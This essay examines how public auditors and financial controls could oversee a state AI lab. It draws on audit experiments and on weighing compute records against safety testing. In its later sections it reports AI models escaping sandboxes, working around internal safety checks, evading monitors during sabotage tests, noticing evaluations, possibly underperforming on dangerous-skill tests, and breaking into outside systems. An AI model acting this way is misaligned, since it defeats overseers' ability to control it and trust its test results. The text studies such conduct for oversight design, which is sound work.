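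Auditors also track what happens to their recommendations. The National Audit Office says that the government accepted, or partly accepted, 96 percent of its value-for-money recommendations in the six years to March 2025. That figure doesn't measure how many the government carried out, and an official who dislikes a recommendation may find it easier to accept it and do nothing than to reject it. GAO uses a stricter measure, the share of its recommendations carried out within four years. In recent years, that share has been roughly 70 to 80 percent for US agencies.

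The French auditors reported a lower implementation rate from a much smaller sample. By November 2025, they judged that the government had implemented four of their seven recommendations from April 2023, partly implemented two and ignored one. The government's steps on those four included defining some performance indicators, setting up a committee and adding environmental assessments to its AI schemes. The auditors counted the assessments as implementation, though they wanted better monitoring of the impact. The ignored recommendation was to forecast how many AI-trained teachers and researchers the country would need, and plan their training. One of the partly implemented recommendations was to produce a single budget document for AI policy. France now has one for the strategy itself, but nothing that covers all the state's spending on AI. The government had made the most progress on the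 easier recommendations, which a simple percentage would not show.

Some auditors can go beyond recommendations. France's Cour des comptes is also a court, and since 2023 one of its chambers has been able to fine public managers up to six months' pay for serious breaches of financial rules that cause significant losses. If the director of a French state AI lab broke those rules to sign a computing contract that caused heavy losses, the chamber could fine the director personally. But it has no power over ministers, and an official can generally avoid a fine by producing a superior's written order. The chamber also could not fine the director for releasing a dangerous model if the release broke no financial rule.

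In Malaysia, the Auditor-General can refer serious irregularities to a special committee. Bernama reported that in February 2026 she referred the case of a public university that had signed cooperation agreements without the finance minister's approval. A state AI institute inside a university might well face the same procedure if it let a private company use its models or data without permission.

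The most direct sanction is to take the money back. MOSTI promised to recover unspent research grants after the same Malaysian report found that some grant holders had not returned them. Free Malaysia Today's *Audit report reveals 273 issues at federal, state levels* (2026) reports RM316.68 million in recoveries and repayments across the whole government through the Auditor-General's tracking system between 2024 and December 2025. In the United States, the Energy Department can refuse to reimburse a national laboratory's contractor for charges that auditors find its contract does not allow, so the contractor's shareholders or parent university bear the cost. Recovery works less well against a lab that the state owns outright, because the government would be taking money from itself, and perhaps from the lab's safety team.

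### Can an auditor criticise the decision to release a model?

A British auditor can criticise how a minister decided to release a model, but not the policy goal behind the decision. The National Audit Act 1983 lets the Comptroller and Auditor General carry out performance audits but does not entitle him "to question the merits of the policy objectives".

In a 2024 investigation of the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, for example, the National Audit Office reported that Britain had agreed to pay at least £370 million, with further payments for each person sent. The auditors did not say whether the plan was right, but their figures were very useful to people who opposed it.

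Suppose a minister orders the state lab to publish a powerful model's parameters so that British companies can build on it for free. The auditor could ask whether the minister had seen the outside testers' results, whether officials had compared publication with offering the model as a hosted service, and whether anybody had estimated the cost of dealing with misuse. He could also report any test that the lab had skipped in breach of its own rules, and check two years later whether any companies had benefited. He could not say that helping British companies was a bad aim.

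The line between an aim and a method is not always clear, and the government can partly decide where to draw it. If the minister's stated objective is to help businesses, publishing the model is only one way to do that, and the auditor can compare it with others. But if government policy requires every publicly funded model to be open, openness is itself the objective, and the auditor has much less room to ask whether this model should have been an exception.

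There is a good reason for the rule against auditors questioning the merits of policy. The auditor is not elected, and he relies on officials of every government to accept his figures as fair. If he opposed a minister's policy on AI, her supporters could dismiss the rest of his work as politics. But the rule also means that he may be able to say least about the most important safety decision, especially when the minister made it openly, with good advice and within the law. She could have read every test result, understood that the model would help criminals, and released it anyway because she thought the economic benefits were worth it. An auditor could report that she knew the risk, but Parliament would have to decide whether she was right to take it.

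French auditors have more freedom than British ones to question policy. The constitution gives the Cour des comptes a role in evaluating public policies. In its 2025 audit, the Cour criticised the government's priorities, arguing that two phases of the AI strategy had neglected training, small businesses and the wider public. It could probably also go further than a British auditor in questioning a policy of open release. But the Cour could not say whether a particular model was safe to release without evidence about that model, and its investigators spent the spring of 2025 collecting budgets and interviewing officials.

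## Do checks before spending work better than audits afterwards?

Checks before spending suit the few large decisions that are irreversible, while audits suit the many small ones that can be corrected the next year. Theory supports this division fairly well, and field evidence supports parts of it. However, none of the main experiments directly compared public bodies under prior checks with others under later audits, and none involved an AI developer.

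### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

The standard theory comes from accident law. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares regulation, which requires precautions before anything goes wrong, with liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause. Liability also encourages precautions, because a factory owner who expects to pay for an explosion has a reason to buy a better valve now, even if no official tells him to.

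Making developers pay for harm afterwards can fail to get them to test first, as these invented figures show. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 percent chance of causing £1,000 million of harm, and a £4 million test would halve that chance. On average the test prevents £5 million of harm, so a developer that expected to pay for all the harm would buy it. A developer with only £200 million can't lose more than that, so the test saves it just £1 million on average and it would skip the test. If the victims also have only an even chance of tracing the harm to the developer, the saving falls to £500,000.

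According to Shavell, which approach is better depends on four conditions: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For a state AI lab, some of these conditions favor checks before spending and others favor audits afterwards.

The lab usually knows more about its models than a ministry does, which is a reason to let it decide and judge its decisions afterwards. Its researchers have seen the training data and the trial models, whereas a ministry that writes one rule for every model will make it too strict for some and too lax for others. But the lab's advantage is smaller than a factory owner's, because developers cannot always predict what a large model will be able to do. Outsiders also know more about some risks. An intelligence agency, for example, may have a better idea of who would misuse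 a model and how.

The state can nearly always pay for harm caused by its own lab, so victims might do better than if a small company had harmed them. But the money would come from taxpayers, not from the managers who skipped a test. The US government also generally cannot be sued over its officials' policy judgements, and a court might well treat the release of a model as one.

The United States has had a similar problem with the contractors that run its nuclear sites. The government promised to cover their liability for nuclear accidents, which removed much of their financial reason to be careful. In 1988 Congress let the Energy Department fine these contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules even if no accident had happened. But it exempted several laboratory operators, including the University of Chicago, which ran Argonne.

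The chance that those responsible for harm will escape a penalty is a reason to prefer prior checks. Someone who loses money to a fraudster may never learn which model the fraudster used, and the director who released it may have left years earlier. The administrative cost of prior checks rises with the number of decisions, because officials must pay for a check every time but for an investigation only when they have a reason to open one. Prior approval is therefore a cheap way to control three large training runs, but a poor one for thousands of small experiments.

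Shavell concluded that activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints in advance. A model that could help someone make a weapon seems to pose that kind of hazard, unlike one that sometimes gets train times wrong.

Unlike liability, an audit doesn't have to wait for harm. If a lab finishes paying for a model in March and plans to release it in October, an audit in June comes after the spending but before the danger. If the auditor found that nobody had tested the model, the lab could still test it before release.

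### When the state always pays

State ownership weakens every kind of financial threat. The Hungarian economist János Kornai saw that state-owned factories in socialist economies rarely closed, however much money they lost, because the government covered their losses with subsidies, tax relief and easy loans. He called this a soft budget constraint. Its main effect comes before any rescue, because managers who expect to be rescued have less reason to control costs or avoid mistakes.

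A ministry can have good reason to rescue a project that it should never have funded. A lab might ask for £200 million to build a model worth £250 million to the country, although its managers know that it will cost nearer £400 million. When the money runs out, the ministry gains by paying another £200 million, because that would still complete a model worth £250 million. In total, however, it spends £400 million on something worth £250 million. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 that a funder can end up in this position without being foolish or corrupt.

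A government has good reasons to rescue its AI lab. Other ministries may rely on the lab's model, the lab may be the only serious developer working in the national language, and a minister has probably praised it in public. The lab's managers would therefore have little reason to believe a threat to halve its budget after a bad audit.

The ministry's position is much stronger before the money is spent. Britain cancelled its planned supercomputer in 2024, before buying the machine. Cancelling would have been far harder with half the processors installed. A lab's first stage should therefore be small enough that the ministry can afford to write it off. Penalties for individuals also work better than penalties for the lab when the lab expects the state to cover its losses, because the state can replace a director without losing the model.

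### What prior approval costs

The best experiment on prior approval found that the state saved money by requiring less of it. For *The allocation of authority in organizations*, Bandiera, Khan and colleagues (2021) worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 officials who bought everyday goods such as paper and pens for public offices. The accountant general's staff normally had to approve each bill before the supplier was paid, a check known as pre-audit. Some of the accountant general's offices delayed approvals until the end of the financial year.

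The researchers randomly gave some of the buyers more authority. These officials got a cash allowance they could spend without pre-audit, a fixed list of the documents the accountant general could demand, and more regular budget releases. Another group could earn bonuses for good value, a third got both the authority and the bonuses, and a fourth got neither.

Giving buyers more authority, without bonuses, reduced prices by 9 percent without reducing quality. The effect was stronger where the approving office tended to delay. Bonuses had little effect except where approvals came on time, presumably because buyers can't do much to earn a bonus while they wait for someone else to approve their bills.

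VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the experiment, argues that elaborate pre-audit probably does more harm than good in many places, and that greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards could work better. The results support the first claim more than the second, because the researchers changed the prior checks but not the later audits. Punjab's pre-audit also came too late, after the official had chosen the goods and the supplier, so it could delay the payment but hardly improve the purchase.

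A check before spending works only if someone is willing to withhold the money. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads, typically with about $8,800 of public money. Each village received its money in three parts, and the builders could get the next part only after an open meeting approved their account of how they had spent the last one. Even with this stage gate, about 24 percent of the spending went missing.

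The meetings were the weak point. Only 30 to 50 of the roughly 2,500 adults in an average village usually came, and most of them were from the local elite. Somebody raised a possible corruption problem at roughly 7 percent of the meetings, and only about 3 percent of the meetings led to a serious response, such as replacing a supplier. In some villages Olken's team handed out hundreds of invitations, which brought about 15 more people to each meeting but did not measurably reduce the total that went missing. They did reduce missing wages, which the villagers had a personal interest in watching. A committee made up of a state lab's friends, or of people who could not understand a test report, might be just as easy to satisfy.

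### The threat of an audit

Olken's main experiment tested the effect of audits. The national audit agency normally audited about 4 percent of these projects. Before construction began, Olken's team told randomly chosen villages that the agency would certainly audit their project and that the auditors would read out the findings at a village meeting.

Olken measured how much money had gone missing by comparing what each village reported spending on its road with an estimate of what the road had cost. For the estimate, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and measured the sand, rock and gravel, while other researchers asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The team also built four short roads of its own to learn how much material disappears in honest construction.

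In villages that expected only the usual audits, 27.7 percent of spending on the road's main items was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that were sure they would be audited. Some versions of the calculation give a smaller and less certain reduction for the road alone, but the results vary less when they include related work such as drains and retaining walls.

The audits seem to have worked mainly as a threat. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that had already had an early visit did no better than those still waiting for their first. Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of the villages, but these were usually procedural, such as a missing receipt or a badly kept ledger, and would not have been enough to convict anyone of theft.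 The largest improvement came in villages whose heads faced election within two years and so had more to lose.

Brazil provides evidence on a much larger scale. From 2003 the federal comptroller's office picked municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for one or two weeks to examine how it used federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compared municipalities drawn for the first time with others that had been audited before. Because the lottery chose them, the two groups were otherwise much alike.

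Corruption was about 8 percent lower in municipalities that had been audited before. A past audit also raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by 20 percent. News of audits spread as well, and in municipalities with local media, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5 percent. Using a model of mayors' behaviour, Avis and colleagues attributed 72 percent of the reduction in corruption from past audits to fear of legal consequences. The chance of selection in any one lottery averaged only 1.3 percent, so even rare audits can apparently deter corruption, provided that prosecutors act on the findings.

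The audits did not reduce mismanagement, a category that included badly completed documents and poorly stored medical equipment. This is discouraging for AI oversight. A lab that releases a model too early is more likely to be careless or overconfident than to be stealing, and fear of prosecution can't do much to prevent mistakes that managers don't know they are making.

Related studies mostly find that audits reduce corruption, but they give reasons to doubt that the effect lasts or reaches everyone. Avis and colleagues describe another Brazilian trial, in which the comptroller told 120 municipalities in 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent. In Puerto Rico, audit reports published just before elections reduced corruption at first, but the improvement later faded.

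Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, used Brazil's lottery audits to study bureaucrats instead of elected politicians. The only short-run improvement they found was in management practices. It lasted four years and appeared only in highly corrupt municipalities. Like these bureaucrats, a lab director is appointed, so these results may apply better to a state lab than the results for mayors.

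### When audits punish the careful

An audit can also lead people to behave worse. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found this in Chile, where the government had been encouraging public bodies to buy through open auctions instead of choosing a supplier directly. The comptroller audited a larger share of the bodies above certain cut-offs in its selection process, so the researchers could compare the later purchases of bodies just above a cut-off with those of similar bodies just below it.

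After an audit, public bodies held fewer auctions and made more direct contracts. They justified more than half of this shift by claiming an emergency, the excuse that officials were most likely to overuse. The bodies did not spend less overall or buy different things, but more of their contracts went to small firms, local firms and firms that had supplied them before. There was some evidence that prices also rose. This surprised the comptroller's leadership, who had assumed that audits would, if anything, encourage auctions.

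The explanation was in the auditors' checklist, which had 53 possible checks that applied mainly to auctions and between four and seven for a direct contract. If an official has a 2 percent chance of making a mistake on each item the auditor checks, she has a 66 percent chance of making at least one mistake over 53 checks and a 10 percent chance over five. In real audits the gap was smaller, but auditors still ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts and recorded twice as many infractions.

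Formal punishment was rare, but 73 percent of the procurement officers surveyed thought the overall consequences of an infraction were at least as bad as losing 5 percent of a year's income. They worried about their careers and reputations. There was also no particular reason to expect Chilean officials to dodge the rules, since Transparency International then ranked Chile 20th cleanest out of 176 countries, one place behind the United States.

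A state AI lab could easily repeat this pattern. A formal release with outside testers produces contracts, test plans, reports and minutes in which an auditor can find faults. An informal "research preview" may leave very few records. If the auditor counts errors, a team that tested its model properly will look worse than one that didn't, and more teams will choose research previews. To avoid this, the auditor should first check whether the lab chose the right procedure, and should treat a missing test as a worse fault than a badly documented one. Gerardino and colleagues also suggest varying the likelihood of an audit, or the penalty, according to the procedure.

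Indonesian officials also seem to have taken advantage of the auditors not checking who had worked on the roads. Relatives of a project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it in villages expecting an audit. About 30 percent of all households had such work. Olken could not rule out that the relatives were simply reliable workers, but thought it more likely that favours had replaced some of the theft. At an AI lab, managers who know that the auditor will examine only training runs might move risky work into fine-tuning.

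### From village roads to AI models

Some of these lessons should carry over to AI developers. An auditor can't visit every village road, but in a country with three large training runs a year, it could audit all of them and tell the labs so in advance. The auditor should also pay more attention to quantities than to prices. In Indonesia the villages reported roughly honest prices, which anyone could check with a supplier, and nearly all the missing money had been claimed for materials and labour that the projects had not used. A lab's price per GPU hour is similarly easy to compare with the market, but it is much harder to find out how many hours the lab used, and for what.

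These experiments are a poorer guide to safety because they dealt with frequent problems that could be counted. A quarter of the road money was missing, so a few hundred villages were enough to show the difference an audit made. Suppose instead that 1 percent of model releases cause a serious incident and that a new check would halve the rate. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 4,700 releases with the check and 4,700 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The world's state AI labs together will not produce that many important models for a very long time. A ministry will have to choose its safety checks largely on reasoning and on evidence about near misses, and it should be suspicious of anyone who claims to have proved that its checks work.

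The researchers also did not study irreversible harm. An Indonesian village could make an official return stolen money, and a Brazilian town could elect a better mayor. But once a lab publishes a dangerous model's parameters, an audit might improve the lab's next decision but could not recover the copies.

The Punjab result has the opposite limit, because it concerns small purchases. An official who buys the wrong pens wastes little money, so a check that raises prices by delaying payment is rarely worth having. A mistake in a lab's largest training run could cost far more than the delay, so the result does not show that the lab should be free to start that run without approval.

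### Which check for which decision

For a state lab, the theory and the evidence together suggest a division like this:

| Decision | Main check | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine purchases within an approved budget | Audit of a random sample | There are many of them, mistakes are small, and waiting for approval can raise prices |
| Small experiments | Audit of the computer logs | Officials cannot sensibly approve thousands of them |
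| The largest training runs | Approval, with compute released in parts | The ministry can still refuse without losing much |
| Removing a model's safeguards | Approval, whatever the cost | The work is cheap enough to escape a spending limit |
| Offering a model as a hosted service | Approval at launch, then regular audits | The lab can withdraw the service if an auditor finds a problem |
| Publishing a model's parameters | Approval after outside tests | Nobody can withdraw the copies |

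Decisions that need approval also need an audit. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither regulation nor liability alone reduces risk to the right level. The regulator knows too little to set the perfect rule, and the threat of liability is too weak because injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. The two generally work better together. When injurers also face liability, the rule can be less strict than it would have to be alone, because people who know their activity is unusually dangerous have a reason to do more than the minimum.

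A ministry could apply this by requiring just one outside test for every large model. A director who released a model after only that test could still lose her job if the lab's own experiments had shown that the model was exceptionally dangerous. This works only if passing the test is not a complete defence, since managers would otherwise have no reason to look for dangers the test had missed.

Audits also encourage labs to be more honest when they seek approval. Officials who approve spending usually have to rely on documents that the lab gives them. An auditor can later ask the testers whether anyone removed their worst results, and a team that expects that question has less reason to make its model look better than it is. Approvals in turn help auditors by recording what the lab promised, as the letter about spending approvals did for Malaysia's auditors.

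The auditor should examine the ministry as well as the lab. He can check how often its officials waived the tests, how long they took over each decision, and whether their questions ever changed a project. A published list of delays might have put pressure on Punjab's approving offices much sooner. If a lab's approvals take nine weeks and have never changed a project, the ministry should redesign the check or abolish it.

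## Can financial records reveal a dangerous model or a bad safety decision?

Financial records can show that a lab has trained a large model, but they rarely show that the model is dangerous. Some of the riskiest decisions at an AI lab cost almost nothing and others save money, so an official who looks for large or irregular spending will miss them. Records of how the lab used its processors and an audit of whether it ran the required tests are more helpful, but both need evidence that the accounts do not contain.

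### What safety oversight examines

Safety oversight includes finding out what a model can do. In a capability test, testers give the model a difficult task, such as finding a security flaw in a program, and often switch off its protections to see its full ability. Developers publish many of the results in a system card, a document that describes a new model's tests and known risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different protections. Anthropic found that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons of these kinds.

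A model may have an ability and never use it, so testers also study how it behaves. Before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic gave it more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). The model could complete most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the tasks, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

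Safeguards need their own tests because many of them are separate from the model. They include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of conversations and limits on who may use the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, describes tests in which the model carried out tasks on a computer as an agent, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic normally applies. It refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. A lab can therefore make a model's users much less safe by changing the software around the model, without retraining it.

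Overseers also read incident reports. Anthropic disclosed that it had caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks inside the company in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

An overseer who wants to judge a release needs the developer's reasons as well as the test results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and so required stronger safeguards during development and before release. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) set out the case for releasing it, along with some contrary evidence, such as the finding that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. *Who Can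 Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers write such a record before every important decision, naming who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and who decided.

### How it differs from financial oversight

| | Financial oversight | Safety oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | How much the lab spent, on what, and with whose permission | What the model can do, how it behaves, and how the lab makes decisions about it |
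| Evidence | Contracts, invoices, ledgers, approvals | Test results, transcripts, incident reports, written reasons for a release |
| Skill | Accounting, law, procurement | Machine learning, plus knowledge of the possible harm, such as biology or computer security |
| Timing | Before the lab commits money, then usually months after the year ends | During training, before release, and for as long as people can use the model |
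| Power to stop | A ministry can refuse money; an auditor can only report | The developer's managers can stop a release; outside testers usually cannot |

The skills needed for financial audits and AI audits overlap a little. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides audits of advanced AI into audits of governance, security and the model itself. A public auditor already knows how to examine governance, for example by checking who approved a release and whether that person had the authority, but would need different staff to test the model.

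Financial evidence is usually easier to interpret than safety test results. Two auditors who read the same invoice should get the same figure, but testers can disagree about a safety result or learn nothing from it. In one test of Mythos 5.1, a version without safeguards planned covert influence campaigns and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared saturated, meaning that capable models score too well for the test to distinguish between them. Earlier in the year, most of Anthropic's tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do research on its own had also become saturated. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic based its conclusion about this ability mainly on a survey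 of 16 employees.

An invoice also stays the same when an auditor looks at it, whereas a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this problem among the limitations of its own assessment. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, includes the danger that models will deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous skill. The problem may be growing. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from an automated audit got a score that apparently meant the model had noticed the test and let that influence a choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, so a reader cannot tell how far to discount the results.

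People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold even when they have good test results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic about biological weapons but disagreed about whether the model was speeding up AI research enough to cross another threshold. He cited a METR estimate that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and potentially up to three times as fast.

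Public auditors have a large advantage over most safety testers because they have a legal right to documents. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. When METR reviewed part of the company's August risk report, it worked only from that report, and Anthropic could veto publication. A national auditor who needed a ministry's permission to publish would not count as independent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing, that they did not change their conclusions, and that they expect better terms in future.

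### Five decisions at the invented lab

Suppose the invented British lab, with its £2,000 million a year, has an auditor who sets materiality at 1 percent of spending, or £20 million. The lab must also get outside approval for any project above £50 million. Its managers make five decisions in one year:

| Decision | Change in spending | As a share of £20 million | Outside approval? | Effect on the accounts |
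| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start a training run | £300 million more | 1,500% | Yes | A very large compute cost |
| Fine-tune a model, which adds a dangerous skill | £200,000 more | 1% | No | Almost invisible |
| Publish a model's parameters | Almost none | 0% | No | Usually none |
| Remove a safeguard | £12 million less a year | 60% | No | A cheaper service |
| Cancel a safety test | £500,000 less | 2.5% | No | A small underspend |

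Only the training run needs approval. The approval process gives the ministry a good opportunity to ask about tests, but the model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can know exactly what it will be able to do. The price doesn't help much either, because a run could use £300 million of processor time whether the resulting model is good at forecasting the weather or at hacking power stations.

The fine-tune would have to cost 250 times as much to reach the approval limit. If the lab used its own processors, it would receive no separate invoice. A manager reading the monthly figures could at most see a slightly higher electricity bill, and would have no reason to connect it with a model that had just become much better at attacking computer networks.

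Publishing a model's parameters might take an engineer an afternoon and would not usually show up in the accounts. If the lab had recorded the model as a £100 million asset, however, writing it off would produce a material entry. But the entry would appear months after the release and would be just as large for a harmless model.

The safeguard in this example is a system that monitors users' conversations for signs of misuse. The £12 million is an assumed figure, equal to 3 percent of what the lab spends on serving users. OpenAI added misalignment monitoring to Astra, which looks for harmful behaviour by the model itself. It describes the compute cost as significant but gives no figure. A state lab that switched off its monitoring would look more efficient, and a finance official who knew only the cost per user might approve.

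A safeguard can also stop working without anyone making a spending decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a software setting disabled the filters and logging for eleven months on platforms that about 50,000 people used to help train and test models. At an illustrative tenth of a penny each, filtering all 133 million exchanges would have cost £133,000, far too little for a large company's auditor to notice that the expense was missing. Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts, and its staff read the 62 high-risk ones that had not come from its own teams or from deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

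Cancelling the test would save half a percent of the lab's £100 million budget for safety and security. Leaving a job unfilled could easily save as much. The cancellation might be sensible if another team had already done the same test or the lab had abandoned the model.

The total safety budget would be hard to interpret even if every figure were correct. OpenAI added expensive monitoring when it released a model with more dangerous cyber abilities than any of its earlier models. A reader who saw safety spending rise at the state lab could not tell whether the managers had become more careful, the models had become more dangerous, or both.

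### When a small sum matters

Auditors can treat a small sum as material by nature, but only if it involves an error or a breach of the rules. If the lab recorded the £200,000 correctly and had permission to spend it, a financial auditor has nothing to report, however dangerous the new skill is.

As with the restricted chatbot, a rule in the ministry's funding letter could make it a breach to do this work without the board's consent, however little it costs. The rule would also have to cover accidental results, because a team might add a dangerous skill while trying to make the model better at ordinary programming. Requiring teams to retest models after fine-tuning would address this more reliably than asking what they intended.

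Someone would still have to find the breach. Auditors often sample by value, picking individual pounds at regular intervals and examining the payments that contain them. An auditor making 200 selections from £2,000 million picks one pound in every £10 million. She is certain to examine the contract for the largest run, but a separate £200,000 payment has only a 2 percent chance of selection. Sampling payments cannot find an uploaded file or a cancelled test, because neither act involves a payment.

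The auditor would need to sample models instead of pounds. The lab could give her an inventory of its models, with every version it had released and the tests each one required. This would be a small change to her method, but it depends on a complete inventory, and managers who wrote the list themselves might leave out the model that mattered.

### What compute records can expose

Compute records, such as job logs, electricity readings and cloud bills, can help to check whether the inventory is complete. They are among the few financial documents that are also direct evidence about AI development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists cloud companies' billing records and other customer data as the starting point for checking whether developers have reported their training runs.

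Comparing job logs with the register of training runs is a simple form of compute accounting, in which a developer explains what all its processors did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use this to prove that it did no training run above some limit. It would show that none of its jobs contributed to such a run, and that those jobs add up to the full capacity of its data centres, leaving no capacity for a hidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the same argument for treaties. An inspector who knows how many chips a country has, and that they were nearly always busy, can expect it to disclose every job, because an omitted job would leave chip time unexplained.

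The developer might still lie about what a computing job was for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that it happened as described. Such checks should be easier for a national auditor than for a treaty inspector, because the auditor can visit the lab and question its staff.

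At the invented lab, compute accounting would detect large secret uses of compute very well, but not small ones. Accounting for 99.9 percent of the lab's £1,200 million compute spending would be an extraordinary achievement for the auditor, but the remaining £1.2 million would still pay for six of the £200,000 fine-tunes.

Software can help spot falsely labelled jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic. But if false labels are rare, most of the jobs flagged at that accuracy will be correctly labelled. Suppose the lab had labelled 10,000 jobs as something other than training, and 20 of those labels were false. A classifier that was right 95 percent of the time for both kinds of job would catch 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 500 others. Accuracy also falls if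 a developer spreads a run across several cloud providers.

Some researchers are trying to verify what a lab's processors are doing without relying on the lab's own logs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current going into a GPU while it was idle, serving users or training. A statistical model fitted to a recording of permitted work, which excluded training, detected all 188 episodes in which hidden training was mixed with that work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate with confidence, but at that rate, 4,096 processors with a monitor each would produce about 465 false alarms an hour. Kimpson warns that if the recording of permitted work is corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

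His test suits a data centre that is forbidden to train models. The invented lab trains them every day, so an auditor there would need to tell approved training from unapproved, which is much harder. None of these methods shows what a model learned, because a training run on poetry can use the same processors for the same number of hours as one on dangerous chemistry.

Compute records could do more to reveal a missing safeguard. An auditor could compare the number of conversations the lab served with the number its filters checked, and a large difference would need an explanation. This might have exposed Anthropic's gap much sooner, but only if the auditor had included the affected platforms. The company has since acknowledged that its February risk report did not treat those platforms as a source of risk.

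A release of model parameters is easy to detect because it is public. The auditor needs to find out who allowed it and what that person knew.

### Did the required tests take place?

A performance audit can address those questions directly. The auditor would take the list of tests the lab had to run, ask for the signed report on each, and find out who cancelled any test without one. She could find the cancelled £500,000 test this way without opening the ledger. She could also ask whether the board saw the test results before it published the parameters, or whether anyone estimated the harm that removing the safeguard might cause.

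This is the most useful of the three replies, because it can cover all five decisions, including those that cost nothing. But like Malaysia's auditors, she would need a specific requirement to check against. Without one, she could call the cancellation of the £500,000 test unwise but not a breach, and she would need an expert to support even that judgement. Her audit might also come too late to affect a release, unless the ministry had arranged it beforehand.

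A completed test may also provide little information. An auditor with a checklist would have marked Anthropic's influence test as done, although the company found the result inconclusive. Published figures can also be wrong. Astra's release began on 3 September. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the earlier evaluation incorrectly. An auditor who compared the original figures with the company's records might well have found that they matched, and approved them.

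The auditor should therefore ask what the lab did with each result, including whether it responded to an inconclusive test by running a better one, adding a safeguard or delaying the release. The decision records that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would help, especially because they would also cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that people must record objections before the decision, because a record added later does not prove that an objection could have changed anything.

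### Would the accounts have shown the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, models at private laboratories repeatedly took unauthorised actions, including breaking into other organisations' computer systems. The laboratories' accounts would almost certainly not have shown this, because the models were using compute already set aside for training and testing, and the break-ins would not have generated a separate invoice.

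A register of training runs and tests might have missed it too. An entry could have accurately described an approved cybersecurity test, including its cost and manager, while the model did something its testers had not intended. Anthropic found its own cases by searching roughly 141,000 test transcripts, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Searching transcripts is ordinary safety oversight, and it depends on the lab having kept them.

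Some consequences of a dangerous model or a bad safety decision would eventually appear in the accounts, perhaps as legal fees or payments to victims. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes pausing some of the riskier training of unreleased models for several weeks while staff built a new monitoring system. A similar pause at a state lab might appear in its budget report as lower processor use than planned, and the finance official would have to ask someone why.

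## Can financial control make a lab less safe?

Financial control can make a lab less safe if it rewards managers for low costs and prompt delivery while nobody can measure how careful they are. For example, managers who expect a finance official to ask why processors stood idle have a reason to keep training, even when a safety pause would be justified. No comparable study of a state AI lab exists, so the evidence for this danger comes from economic theory, US federal purchasing and the space shuttle.

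### Rewarding only the work that can be measured

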